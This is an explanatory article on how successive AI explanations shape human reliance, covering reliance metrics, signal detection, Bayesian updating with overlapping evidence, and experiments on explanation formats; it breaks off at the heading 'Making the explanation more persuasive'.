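# How successive AI explanations affect human decisions: help, over-reliance, under-reliance and when to stop

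## What are successive explanations, and how is reliance measured?

Successive explanations are two or more explanations of an AI model's answer, or the answer followed by explanations, that a person sees one after another before making a final decision. An explanation is anything a system shows to explain why the model gave its answer, such as highlighted words, a similar past case or a written argument. Designers add explanations hoping that people will follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Experiments have given mixed results on whether this works, partly because researchers have measured success in different ways.

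In a small experiment with successive explanations, reported in *Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations*, Chan, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023) asked 32 volunteers to classify blurry, low-resolution photographs. These came from a set of 70, most of them chosen because people and neural networks tend to get them wrong. One participant thought a photograph showed a ginger cat. The screen then showed the model's prediction, "Frog", and explained it with the training image the model treats as most similar, which was also a frog. The participant could press one button to see the next explanation or another to end the trial. This participant came to think the model might be right. Someone else could have viewed all five explanations and kept "cat", or lost patience after two.

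Whether the participant was right to change their mind depends on what was in the photograph, which they had no way to look up. The explanations could only help them guess when to give in.

Most explanations in this research belong to one of four kinds:

- Feature importance marks the parts of the input that counted most towards the answer, such as pixels in a photograph or words in a review.
- Similar examples are cases, often from the model's training data, that resemble the one at hand.
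- A counterfactual is a change to the input that would have changed the answer. Chan and colleagues used the smallest patch that, once covered, makes the model predict something else.
- A written rationale is an argument in ordinary language, like the one a chatbot gives when someone asks it why. It need not match how the model arrived at its answer.

The order in which people see explanations varies too. A person may see the model's answer and then one explanation of it. The volunteers with the blurry photographs could see several explanations of one prediction. In a conversation, the person asks and the model replies over several rounds. In a debate, two experts argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. Someone who uses the same model all day sees explanations across many decisions, so what they learn from one case can affect what they do in later ones. The person may end the sequence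 when satisfied or bored, the system may end it when some condition holds, or the experimenter may fix the number of rounds in advance.

### Trust, confidence, reliance and accuracy

Trust is an attitude, the degree to which a person believes the model is competent and dependable. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire, with items such as "I think I can trust the AI." Confidence is the person's belief that their own decision is correct. Reliance is behaviour, namely whether the final decision follows the model's answer. Accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference between trust and reliance with a bank adviser. A customer may distrust the adviser but follow the advice because it seems the best option available, or trust the adviser but turn down a particular tip.

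In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the reliance that people reported correlated only moderately with how often they followed the system's recommendation (r = 0.425), so it explained less than a fifth of the variation in their behaviour. Confidence can also rise while accuracy falls. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice felt much more confident in their answers than people without it, but the share of questions they got right was about 18 percentage points lower.

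Some studies use the word "reliance" for something closer to trust. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a comparison of a chatbot with a dashboard for industrial tasks, measures "intended reliance", which is people's stated willingness to rely on the system for later tasks. Given the modest correlation above, this is a weak guide to what people will do.

To measure reliance as behaviour, an experimenter needs to know what the person would have answered alone. Schemmer and colleagues therefore had people answer, see the model's advice, and answer again. They excluded cases in which the person's first answer matched the advice. If the person kept that answer, the experimenter can't tell whether they relied on the model or on themselves. If both were wrong at first and the person then answered correctly, it is hard to call the change reliance on either.

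The remaining cases end in one of four ways, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists. A person who was wrong may switch to the right advice or stay put, and a person who was right may stay put or switch to the wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues turn these outcomes into two rates:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases in which the person switches to the model's right answer}}{\text{cases in which the person was first wrong and the model right}}$$

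$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases in which the person keeps their own right answer}}{\text{cases in which the person was first right and the model wrong}}$$

Both measures run from 0 to 1. Someone who scored 1 on both would accept every good correction and reject every bad one. Schemmer and colleagues treat that as a theoretical limit, because some of a model's errors are random, with no pattern a person could learn to spot.

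### A worked example

Suppose a person and a model separately judge the same 100 cases. In this invented example, both are right in 45 cases, only the model in 30, only the person in 15, and neither in 10. In total, the person is right in 60 cases and the model in 75.

Now the person sees the model's answers and may revise. Assume that the 45 cases where both were right stay right and the 10 where both were wrong stay wrong. The person switches in 21 of the 30 cases where only the model was right and holds firm in 6 of the 15 where only the person was right, so final accuracy is 45 + 21 + 6 = 72. After the designers add explanations, the person switches in 27 of the 30 cases and holds firm in 3 of the 15, so final accuracy rises to 45 + 27 + 3 = 75.

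| Measure | Answer only | Answer with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 72 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Relative AI reliance | 21 of 30 (70%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 6 of 15 (40%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Error recovery | 6 of 25 (24%) | 3 of 25 (12%) |

Error recovery, the share of the model's wrong answers for which the person gives the right answer instead, has halved. If the person's job was to catch the model's mistakes (a missed tumour, say), the explanations have made them worse at it. A team that looked only at the first row would miss this and conclude that the explanations worked. The model would also have scored 75 with nobody checking it.

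Accuracy does not show this because it combines the two kinds of reliance. In the example it equals 45, plus 30 times the relative AI reliance, plus 15 times the relative self-reliance. The explanations raised relative AI reliance by 20 percentage points and lowered relative self-reliance by 20, but accuracy rose by three points because the first rate applied to twice as many cases. If the 30 and the 15 were swapped, so that the person was the better judge, the same change in behaviour would lower accuracy by three points. An accuracy result therefore depends as much on the mix of cases in the experiment as on the explanations.

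Experiments have found such trade-offs in both directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included similar examples produced higher relative AI reliance than feature-based explanations, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* reports the reverse among 126 people classifying images. Explanations alongside confidence scores made them better at keeping their own right answers but worse at accepting the model's right answers.

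People switch to the AI's answer less readily than the example suggests. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When the model disagreed with people, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right and rejected its answer 80% of the time if it was wrong.

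### Following more, or telling good advice from bad

Someone who follows the model more often will tend to take more of its good advice and more of its bad advice. Someone who has learned to tell the two apart will take more of the good and less of the bad. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates these changes. Let H be the share of right advice that the person follows, and F the share of wrong advice that the person follows, counting only disagreements. With two possible answers, H is the relative AI reliance and F is one minus the relative self-reliance. Then

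$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, on the normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination between right and wrong advice. A negative c means that the person leans towards accepting advice whatever its quality, and a positive c means that they lean towards rejecting it.

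In the invented example, H rises from 0.7 to 0.9 and F from 0.6 to 0.8. As a result, c falls sharply, from −0.39 to −1.06, while d′ rises only from 0.27 to 0.44, a difference that chance could easily produce with so few cases. The explanations did little except make the person say yes more often.

The same check changes how one reads Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of them saw highlights on the words that had influenced the model. Without highlights, people followed wrong advice 28% of the time and right advice 30% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues took the resulting relative self-reliance of 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the similar rates suggest that people tended to keep their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong. With highlights, the rates were 31% and 39%.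 This wider gap is some evidence that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, though the rise in relative AI reliance was only borderline significant (p = 0.05) and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

More recent work gives little reason to expect explanations to routinely improve discrimination. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. They made people more likely to follow advice, but the experiment found no difference in this effect between correct and incorrect advice. Berger and colleagues examined 16 explanation conditions from four of their datasets and found no clear overall pattern in d′ or c.

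How lenient a person should be depends on the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies signal detection to people who check AI-assisted work for errors. It treats over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. A reviewer who lets through one wrong drug dose to save an hour has set the criterion too leniently, even if their d′ is excellent.

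### Where the measures disagree

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three definitions in use. Ten experiments took what they call the traditional view, in which any wrong final answer after wrong advice is over-reliance. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The other two took a "dominance" view, which asks whether the technology's influence helped or harmed and gives each of the eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer its own name. (Dropping a wrong answer for the model's right one becomes "beneficial over-reliance", a contradiction in terms under the other two definitions.)

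These choices greatly change the measured rate of over-reliance. In the worked example, the person switched to a wrong answer 9 times before seeing the explanations. The traditional view also counts the 10 cases in which both the person and the model were wrong, so over-reliance is 19 of the model's 25 errors, or 76%. Schemmer and colleagues' definition excludes those 10 cases, which makes it 9 of 15, or 60%. Raees and Papangelis also give a formula that divides by all initial disagreements, which makes it 9 of 45, or 20%. Over-reliance rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same denominator. The traditional view also counts every right final answer as appropriate reliance, so its total is the same as accuracy and misses what accuracy misses.

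Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance case by case. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the model when the two disagree, and compare it with the level a rational decision-maker would choose given the same information. The person in the example follows the model in 30 of 45 disagreements, including nine that count as over-reliance when judged case by case. Someone who could tell right advice from wrong perfectly would also follow the model 30 times, because it is right in 30 of the disagreements. By that standard the person's reliance level is correct, but they follow the model in the wrong cases, and Guo and colleagues call the resulting drop in performance discrimination loss. Someone with no means of telling right advice from wrong would do best to follow the model every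 time, because it is right in two-thirds of the disagreements, so by that standard the same person under-relies.

Whether someone over-relied on an AI depends on what they could have known when they decided. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast favoured rain has not made a mistake just because the day stayed dry. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) applies this argument to 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about people's shortcomings. It finds that only 10 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision in at least one condition. In the others, apparent over-reliance may partly reflect participants' guesses about how good the model was or how the experimenters would score them.

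A hospital still needs the case-by-case counts to know how many of the model's errors its doctors catch. But the counts are a poor basis for blaming the doctors, or for deciding whether to work on their ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice or on their general willingness to follow it.

Raees and Papangelis recommend that researchers settle on standard measures, give under-reliance as much attention as over-reliance, and stop treating trust ratings as evidence about behaviour. They also want experiments with people who know the task, since 20 of the 22 experiments used lay participants, and measurements of how reliance changes over time. Measuring change over time matters most for successive explanations, because asking people for one answer before the advice and one after shows only the combined effect of everything in between. To separate the effect of an explanation from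 that of the model's answer, an experimenter needs to either include a comparison group that sees only the answer or ask people again after each step.

Conversation makes reliance even harder to measure. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reviews the usual measures. Agreement is how often the final answer matches the model's. Switch fraction is how often people change their first answer to the model's. Weight of advice, used for numerical estimates, is how far people move towards the advice. Someone who guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. All of these measures require an identifiable piece of advice and a moment when the person accepts or rejects it. A long exchange with a chatbot may have neither. A person can accept an argument but reject the recommendation it supports,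 or adopt the model's framing of a problem in the second round and, in the sixth, reach a conclusion they consider their own.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose tracking what people adopt at each turn, comparing their drafts with the final text, recording whether they check sources, and planting errors to see whether reliance falls when the model is wrong. Results from planted errors are the easiest to compare with those of the older experiments. Because the experimenter knows which answers are wrong, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can still be calculated, provided that people commit to an answer before the conversation begins.

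## How should each further explanation change a person's belief?

To tell whether people change their minds too much or too little after an explanation, an experimenter needs to know how far it should have moved them. Probability theory gives a standard. Take someone who thinks a blurry photograph shows a cat, sees that the model's answer is "Frog", and gives that answer a 30% chance of being right. The odds that the model is right are then 3 to 7. Bayes' rule, the basic theorem for revising probabilities, multiplies those odds by how much likelier this explanation is if the model is right than if it is wrong:

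$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid E)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{right})}{P(E\mid\text{wrong})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If explanations like this one accompany 60% of the model's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, the ratio is 2. The odds then become 6 to 7, and the probability rises to 46%. A ratio below 1 lowers the probability, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

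A rationale should therefore not change anyone's belief if it would have been just as fluent had the model been wrong. In practice, such rationales do change people's beliefs. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to commonsense questions were, and found that the ratings shifted when people read model-written rationales for or against an answer. A model that can argue either side on request will produce an argument whatever the truth is, so the existence of the argument is not evidence. Its content can be evidence if the reader can spot a false step or confirm a fact.

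### Reading the ratio off an experiment

Experiments give a rough idea of how much evidence readers get from explanations. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), high-school graduates judged a model's answers to university-entrance problems too hard for most of them to solve. Half of the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of the right ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 1.11. With a rationale arguing for the answer, they accepted 74.0% and 58.0%, a ratio of 1.28. With arguments both for and against, they accepted 67.7% and 46.9%, a ratio of 1.44. These ratios are small, and they describe readers' verdicts, not the explanations. Even in the two-sided condition, only 59% of the answers readers accepted were right.

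Palod and colleagues' figures don't quite support their conclusion that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who read the model's full reasoning scored about 0.57 on d′, a measure of this ability, compared with 0.54 for those who read the two-sided arguments and 0.16 for those who saw only the answer. With 25 people in each condition, the experiment is too small to rank the formats reliably.

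In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) measured beliefs directly. Their 192 participants gave probabilities for two possible answers to questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, before and after talking to a language model. Averaged on a log scale, the odds they gave to the model's answer rose by a factor of 4.5 when that answer was right and 2.2 when it was wrong.

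People can reasonably become more confident in an answer that turns out to be wrong. The model's original answers were right on three questions in four, so someone who knew only that should have multiplied the odds by 3 every time. Participants knew less, only that the model was right most of the time. Compared with multiplying by 3, the conversations left people with modestly higher odds when the original answer was right and modestly lower odds when it was wrong. Some of this difference came from the model changing its answer. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations after which people answered correctly even though the model's original answer was wrong, and in 20 of them the model had supported the right answer during the chat.

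### When explanations share their evidence

With several explanations, the person multiplies by one ratio after another, but each ratio has to take account of what came before:

$$\text{final odds}=\text{first odds}\times\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(E_i\mid\text{right},E_1,\dots,E_{i-1})}{P(E_i\mid\text{wrong},E_1,\dots,E_{i-1})}$$

A second explanation that only restates the first should not change a person's belief. Once the person has seen the first, the second is equally likely whether the model is right or wrong, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

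Suppose the person who gives "Frog" 30% sees three explanations, and each would count as 2 to 1 evidence if it came alone.

| Explanations seen | All separate evidence | Half shared | All restate one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| One | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| Two | 63% | 52% | 46% |
| Three | 77% | 55% | 46% |

Someone who double counts by treating three restatements as separate evidence ends up 77% confident in "frog" and switches to that answer, even though no single explanation misled them. The right figure is 46%, so they should have kept "cat".

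The "half shared" column extends a formula from *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). For two equally informative sources that share a fraction λ of their evidence, the correct total log-odds is the sum of the two sources' log-odds divided by 1 + λ. For three such sources, the divisor is 1 + 2λ. In this example, the person should switch to "Frog" only if the explanations share less than about 73% of their evidence.

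Explanations of the same prediction usually overlap because the system derives them all from the same input and the same trained model. If the model has learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs, the highlighted pixels may lie in the background, the most similar training image may show a frog on grass, and covering the grass may change the prediction. All three explanations reflect the same association, which may be unreliable. Written rationales have the same problem when the model writes them to justify an answer it has already given. An independent measurement, or a reference work that the model did not draw on, would be better evidence than a fourth explanation.

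An explanation can also be evidence against the model's answer. If two rationales for the same answer contradict each other, and such contradictions are more common when the model is wrong, the person should become less confident that the answer is right.

People often miss the overlap even when they know exactly how it arises. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) paid people to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced an independent estimate. One group saw all four. The other saw computer A's estimate and three averages, each combining A's estimate with that of one other computer. The second group could recover the separate estimates with simple arithmetic, so both groups had the same information. In one round, A's estimate was 2,543, far below the rest, and the correct average of the four was 7,232. The median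 answer was 7,232 in the first group but 6,200 in the second.

Enke and Zimmermann measured how much people neglected the overlap between messages, on a scale from 0 (fully correcting for it) to 1 (ignoring it). The median was 0.68 with overlapping messages and 0.05 with independent ones. Tripling the stakes made people work longer but did not reduce their errors. Most people corrected either almost completely or hardly at all.

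When Enke and Zimmermann used only two computers and one average, the error practically vanished. When people still had only two computers' estimates to recover but saw more messages built from them, some of the error came back (the median was 0.25), so extra messages can cause double counting even when the arithmetic is no harder. In another variation, the same people did both the overlapping and the independent version of the task, which drew attention to the difference, and the vast majority then answered correctly. This suggests that telling readers what two explanations have in common might help, but that is a guess, because averaging numbers is very different from weighing arguments.

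A person's own evidence can overlap with the model's too. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, calculate the benefit of AI help as the value of the information the model adds to what the person already knows, minus a penalty for combining the two badly. Extra information never hurts an ideal decision-maker, because the penalty is zero. It can hurt someone who ignores the overlap, because the penalty may exceed the value of the new information.

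In the model that Kong and colleagues use, someone who ignores the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's, and gives the AI's evidence full weight, can do worse with help than without it if the AI is weak and the person already holds more than half of its evidence. They applied the model to ChatBench, a dataset in which people answered exam questions before and after seeing a language model's response. The estimated overlap was far below half, at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and help raised accuracy from 61% to 82%. But these estimates are for overlap between a person and a language model, and successive explanations from one language model probably overlap far more with each other.

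### What an explanation is worth to someone who has the input

The odds rule covers belief, but whether an explanation is worth showing also depends on what the person will do with that belief. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) starts from a decision problem made up of the possible actions, the possible states of the world, a payoff for each combination, and the probabilities linking the states to what the person sees. In its main example, a doctor chooses whether to order a biopsy. The payoff is 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for an unnecessary one, and a fixed amount in between for no biopsy. If that amount is 0.5, the doctor should order a biopsy when the probability of disease is above 50%. An explanation that raises the doctor's estimate from 10% to 30% is worth nothing, because the decision stays the same.

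For any information V, such as a scan, the best achievable average payoff is

$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_a\ \mathbb{E}_{s\mid v}\,[u(a,s)]\Big]$$

where s is the true state, a the action and u the payoff. This is the score of an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how V relates to the disease and always chooses the best action. Write R∅ for the best score from base rates alone.

Guo and colleagues treat an explanation Z as a function of the input X and the prediction Ŷ. They then prove that it adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both:

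$$R_{X,\hat Y,Z}=R_{X,\hat Y}$$

This follows from the odds rule because, once the scan and the prediction are fixed, the explanation is the same whether or not the patient is ill, so its likelihood ratio is 1. By the same argument, an ideal doctor who has everything the model used gains nothing from the model's prediction either. Anyone who shows a doctor such an explanation therefore assumes that the doctor does not use the scan perfectly.

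This leads to three measures of value.

| Measure | Definition | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | R with the input, minus R∅ | The most that anyone could gain by using the input well |
| Human-complementary value | R with the input, minus R with only people's existing decisions to go on | The part of that gain that people's decisions do not already capture |
| Behavioural value | People's average payoff with the explanation, minus their payoff without it | What the explanation actually changed |

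The theoretic value is the same for every explanation of a given input, so Guo and colleagues compare explanations by calculating how well an ideal decision-maker would do with each explanation alone, and how much each explanation would add to people's existing decisions. In the biopsy example, built from hospital records and chest X-rays, using the input perfectly was worth about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score from base rates. None of the four explanation types they tried captured most of that value by itself, though similar and contrasting cases captured more than feature importance did.

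They also reanalysed two older experiments. In one, where people classified the sentiment of product reviews, the explanations contained almost no useful information that people weren't already using in their decisions, and changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Researchers could have predicted this from a pilot without explanations.

In the other experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people did poorly without explanations and had much more room to improve. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised accuracy by 10 points. But highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the confidence intervals overlap, so much of the benefit may have depended little on which words were highlighted. The behavioural value measures the improvement but not its cause, which is a good reason to include a meaningless explanation as a control.

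### What is left for explanations to do

A student may learn a great deal from a worked solution to a maths problem, even though the solution follows entirely from the problem and would teach an ideal reasoner nothing. Explanations help mostly in this way, by making information people already have usable. Guo and colleagues describe two groups who could benefit. Some people cannot extract everything from the input, as when a doctor overlooks a faint shadow until the system marks it. Others hold sound beliefs but choose badly, perhaps under time pressure, and an explanation may help them estimate whether the prediction is correct. Someone who knows nothing about how the input, the prediction and the truth are related has no basis for judging an explanation, and needs a direct statement such as the probability that the model is right.

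An explanation may also help people combine the model's answer with what only they know. For example, a doctor hears a crackle in one of a patient's lungs, and a model predicts pneumonia from the X-ray. If an explanation shows that the prediction rests on a shadow the doctor had already noticed, the doctor should not count the shadow twice, but can still treat the crackle as additional evidence.

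Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that explanations help with decisions only if they let people verify the model's answer. Guo and colleagues disagree, because an explanation can help without showing whether the answer is right. For instance, it can make people rely more on their private knowledge when the model looks unreliable. The crackle example supports their view, since the doctor can't verify the diagnosis but can still combine the evidence better. For the maths problem, an explanation is useful mainly because it lets people check the steps.

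The proof is also limited to explanations that depend only on the input and the prediction, while a chatbot's explanation can draw on other information. If a chatbot looks up a drug interaction that appears nowhere in the patient's file, its explanation contains new evidence, and even an ideal doctor might change their mind.

There is some evidence that people find useful information in a model's written answers. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between a person's answer and the model's using only the person's confidence and the model's accuracy on that question. With Llama-3.1-8b, the rule did 1.4 percentage points worse than the real participants. They attribute the gap to people being able to read the response and judge its reasoning.

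### How real readers depart from the standard

In practice, people do not multiply their odds by a fixed ratio. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people each judged 160 photographs of faces, giving the probability that the person was over 21 before and after an AI recommendation. Half of the participants knew the AI's record. It gave "over 21" for about 83% of people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were under, so an "over 21" recommendation had a likelihood ratio of about 2.8.

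Someone who started at 2.5% should have moved to about 7%, but people who started there moved to 32% on average. Someone who started near 45% should have reached almost 70%, but people in that range moved up by only about eight points. People treated the same message as roughly 18 to 1 evidence when it contradicted a firm belief and 1.4 to 1 when they were undecided. These averages combine people who knew the AI's record with people who did not, but the pattern appeared in both groups.

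The large changes in belief may have been sensible. People's first judgements were right only 62% of the time, so a belief of 2.5% was often overconfident, and an AI that disagreed gave them reason to doubt their own reading of the photograph as well as to take account of the AI's. Their response to agreement is harder to defend. When people started with a belief above about 62%, an "over 21" recommendation made no difference on average, although it should have made them surer. If people respond to explanations in the same way, further supporting explanations would have little effect once they had accepted the model's answer, which would limit the harm from double counting. Kovach and colleagues gave only one recommendation per face, so their experiment can't show whether this happens.

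People may also give each piece of evidence too little weight. On ChatBench, Kong and colleagues estimated that people gave the AI's information a little over a quarter of the weight it deserved. They measured that information by the model's accuracy over repeated attempts at each question. Participants could not see this accuracy, so they may have underweighted the information partly because they didn't know how reliable it was, not because they distrusted the AI. Kong and colleagues also rejected the idea that people ignored overlap completely, but could not tell from the data how far people allowed for it.

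Underweighting and double counting can cancel out. In the example of three restatements, each worth 2 to 1 alone, someone who counts all three at the weight estimated from ChatBench ends at 44%, close to the correct 46%. If the three explanations were separate evidence, the same person would still end at 44%, but the correct figure would be 77%. Teaching this person to give the model more weight would improve their judgement when the explanations are separate evidence and worsen it when they are restatements. Kong and colleagues similarly argue that, with a single AI signal, low trust can protect people who ignore overlap, so the best level of trust depends on the setting.

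Chan and colleagues, whose system chooses which explanations to show, assume that people update their beliefs by multiplying in a separate factor for each explanation. Given these results, that assumption is at best a convenient approximation. The odds rule is easier to defend as a benchmark, because an experimenter can compare people's beliefs with it without assuming that they follow it. It works best when the experimenter knows how often the model is right and people had a fair chance to learn this. Kovach and colleagues point out that when people had no such chance, there is no single correct Bayesian answer, because the right change in belief depends on what each person assumes about the source.

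The ideal decision-maker's score is harder to calculate than it looks from the formulas. Every chest X-ray is unique, so a calculation that treats each image as its own case would match every image to its correct diagnosis and give a perfect score. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking the result on held-back cases. But a doctor who sees the full image may notice details that the grouping discards, and could then score above the supposed upper limit.

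To work out how much a second explanation should change a person's belief, an experimenter needs to know how often it appears with right answers and how often with wrong ones, among cases where people have already seen the first explanation. Testing each explanation separately cannot provide these rates.

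## What does an explanation add after the AI's answer?

In the shortest sequence, a person sees the model's answer and then one explanation. To separate their effects, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (*The Persuasion Paradox*, 2026) asked 27 people to answer each problem three times: alone, after seeing the model's answer, and after seeing an explanation.

The problems were visual puzzles like those in IQ tests. Each was a three-by-three grid of shapes with one panel missing, and the solver picked the missing panel from eight options. Everyone saw text explanations in one half of the session and heatmaps in the other. In the short texts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, gave the logic behind its answer. The heatmaps showed which parts of the images had most affected the answer of a neural network built for such puzzles.

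| Stage | Accuracy | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the model's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People's accuracy rose by about 13 points when they saw the model's answer, but the explanation didn't raise it further. Their confidence barely changed until they saw the explanation, and then it rose. Cohen and colleagues call this increase in confidence without an increase in accuracy the persuasion paradox.

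Confidence rose by only a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. Nobody answered a third time without being given an explanation, so some of the rise may come from looking at the puzzle for longer.

The finding that accuracy stayed flat is also less certain than it looks. Each half of the session ended early once a person's first answer had differed from the model's four times, so some people may have done as few as eight puzzles. Cohen and colleagues split 206 of the trials by whether the model was right. After the explanation, people's accuracy stayed at 33.7% when the model was wrong and fell from 64.8% to 62.0% when it was right. These results don't suggest that explanations helped people catch errors, but the estimate (an odds ratio of 0.83, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 1.86) is too imprecise to rule out a useful or harmful effect.

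When the model disagreed with them, people who had given their first answer the lowest confidence rating switched to the model's answer 82% of the time, compared with 36% for those who had given the highest rating. The experimenters told participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, which is roughly the average of the neural network's 88% and Claude's 62.5%. People reading Claude's explanations therefore thought its answers were more accurate than they were.

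### Puzzles and logic questions

Cohen and colleagues then ran two larger experiments in which separate groups saw different kinds of help and answered each problem only once. In one, 100 people solved visual puzzles, and in the other, 80 answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Each group of 20 people got ten problems, and the model was right on six of them.

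| Task and help | Followed the model's right answers | Recovered from its wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Puzzles: answer and written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Logic: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic: answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Logic: answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
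| Logic: answer and model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the puzzles, people with no help got 24.6% right, and people who saw only the model's answer got 53.5%. Adding heatmaps (55.0%) or written explanations helped little. Showing the probability the neural network assigned to each of the eight options raised people's accuracy to the model's own 60%. Written explanations had the lowest error recovery of any format.

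Cohen and colleagues conclude in their abstract that explanations "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from the model's errors in visual reasoning. The evidence is weaker than that wording suggests. Each group saw 80 wrong answers in total, so the two recovery rates in the table represent 13 and 30 cases. The gap is wide, but each rate is based on 20 people and four puzzles. The paper reports that recovery differed significantly across the formats (p < .001), but in both experiments the test has the same value as the test for accuracy, so it is unclear whether it measures recovery.

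Cohen and colleagues also chose the ten puzzles for each group separately, so that every group would see six right answers and four wrong ones. People with written explanations saw Claude's mistakes, while people with probabilities saw the neural network's. If Claude's four mistakes fell on harder puzzles, recovery would have been lower whatever people read. The appendices to the revised paper are more cautious than the abstract. According to them, nobody calculated in advance how many participants the experiments needed, and the null results of the staged study should not be given much weight.

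The result is much clearer on the logic questions. People who read the model's explanations scored 12 points higher than the model and significantly higher than every other group (p < .001). They were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones: they followed more of the right answers and corrected more of the wrong ones, though they still missed more than half of the errors.

Written explanations help much more with logic than with shapes. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because an explanation helps more when it comes in the same form as the problem. A logic question is already in words, so the reader can compare the explanation with it directly. With shapes, the reader has to turn the sentence back into a picture, which takes up the visual memory that the puzzle needs.

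This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why people who read the experts' explanations, which were also in words, were 17 points behind those who read the model's. Another difference between the two experiments may matter more. For the puzzles, Cohen and colleagues asked Claude to explain its chosen answer. For the logic questions, they asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on each of the four options, so even when the model picked the wrong option, its explanation discussed the right one, and a careful reader could notice that it fitted better.

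The probabilities on the puzzles also gave people information about answers the model had not chosen. A person who rejects the model's answer still has seven of the eight options left, and the probabilities show which of them the network ranked second. So the most accurate group in both experiments had some information of this kind. On the logic questions the probabilities also covered every option, but they were nearly useless because ChatGPT-5 often gave its own choice a very high probability whether or not it was right. The two-sided arguments that Palod and colleagues tested also produced small gains in discrimination, which fits this account.

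Naming an alternative answer without giving reasons may not be enough, though. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. Showing them the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17 points when its first choice was right. When that choice was wrong, the gain was 5 points, which could be due to chance.

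People also didn't use all the information in the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated how a simple rule would have done on the puzzles. The rule accepted the network's answer whenever its top option led the second by more than ten percentage points, and otherwise kept the person's answer. It would have scored 69.5%, nine points better than the same people scored when they decided for themselves.

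The paper claims more broadly that ratings of trust and clarity predict performance poorly. The staged study supports this, since confidence rose while accuracy did not. The other two experiments suggest the opposite, because the formats people rated highest for understanding, clarity and trust also had the best accuracy. These were the probabilities on the puzzles and the model's explanations on the logic questions.

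### Making the explanation more persuasive

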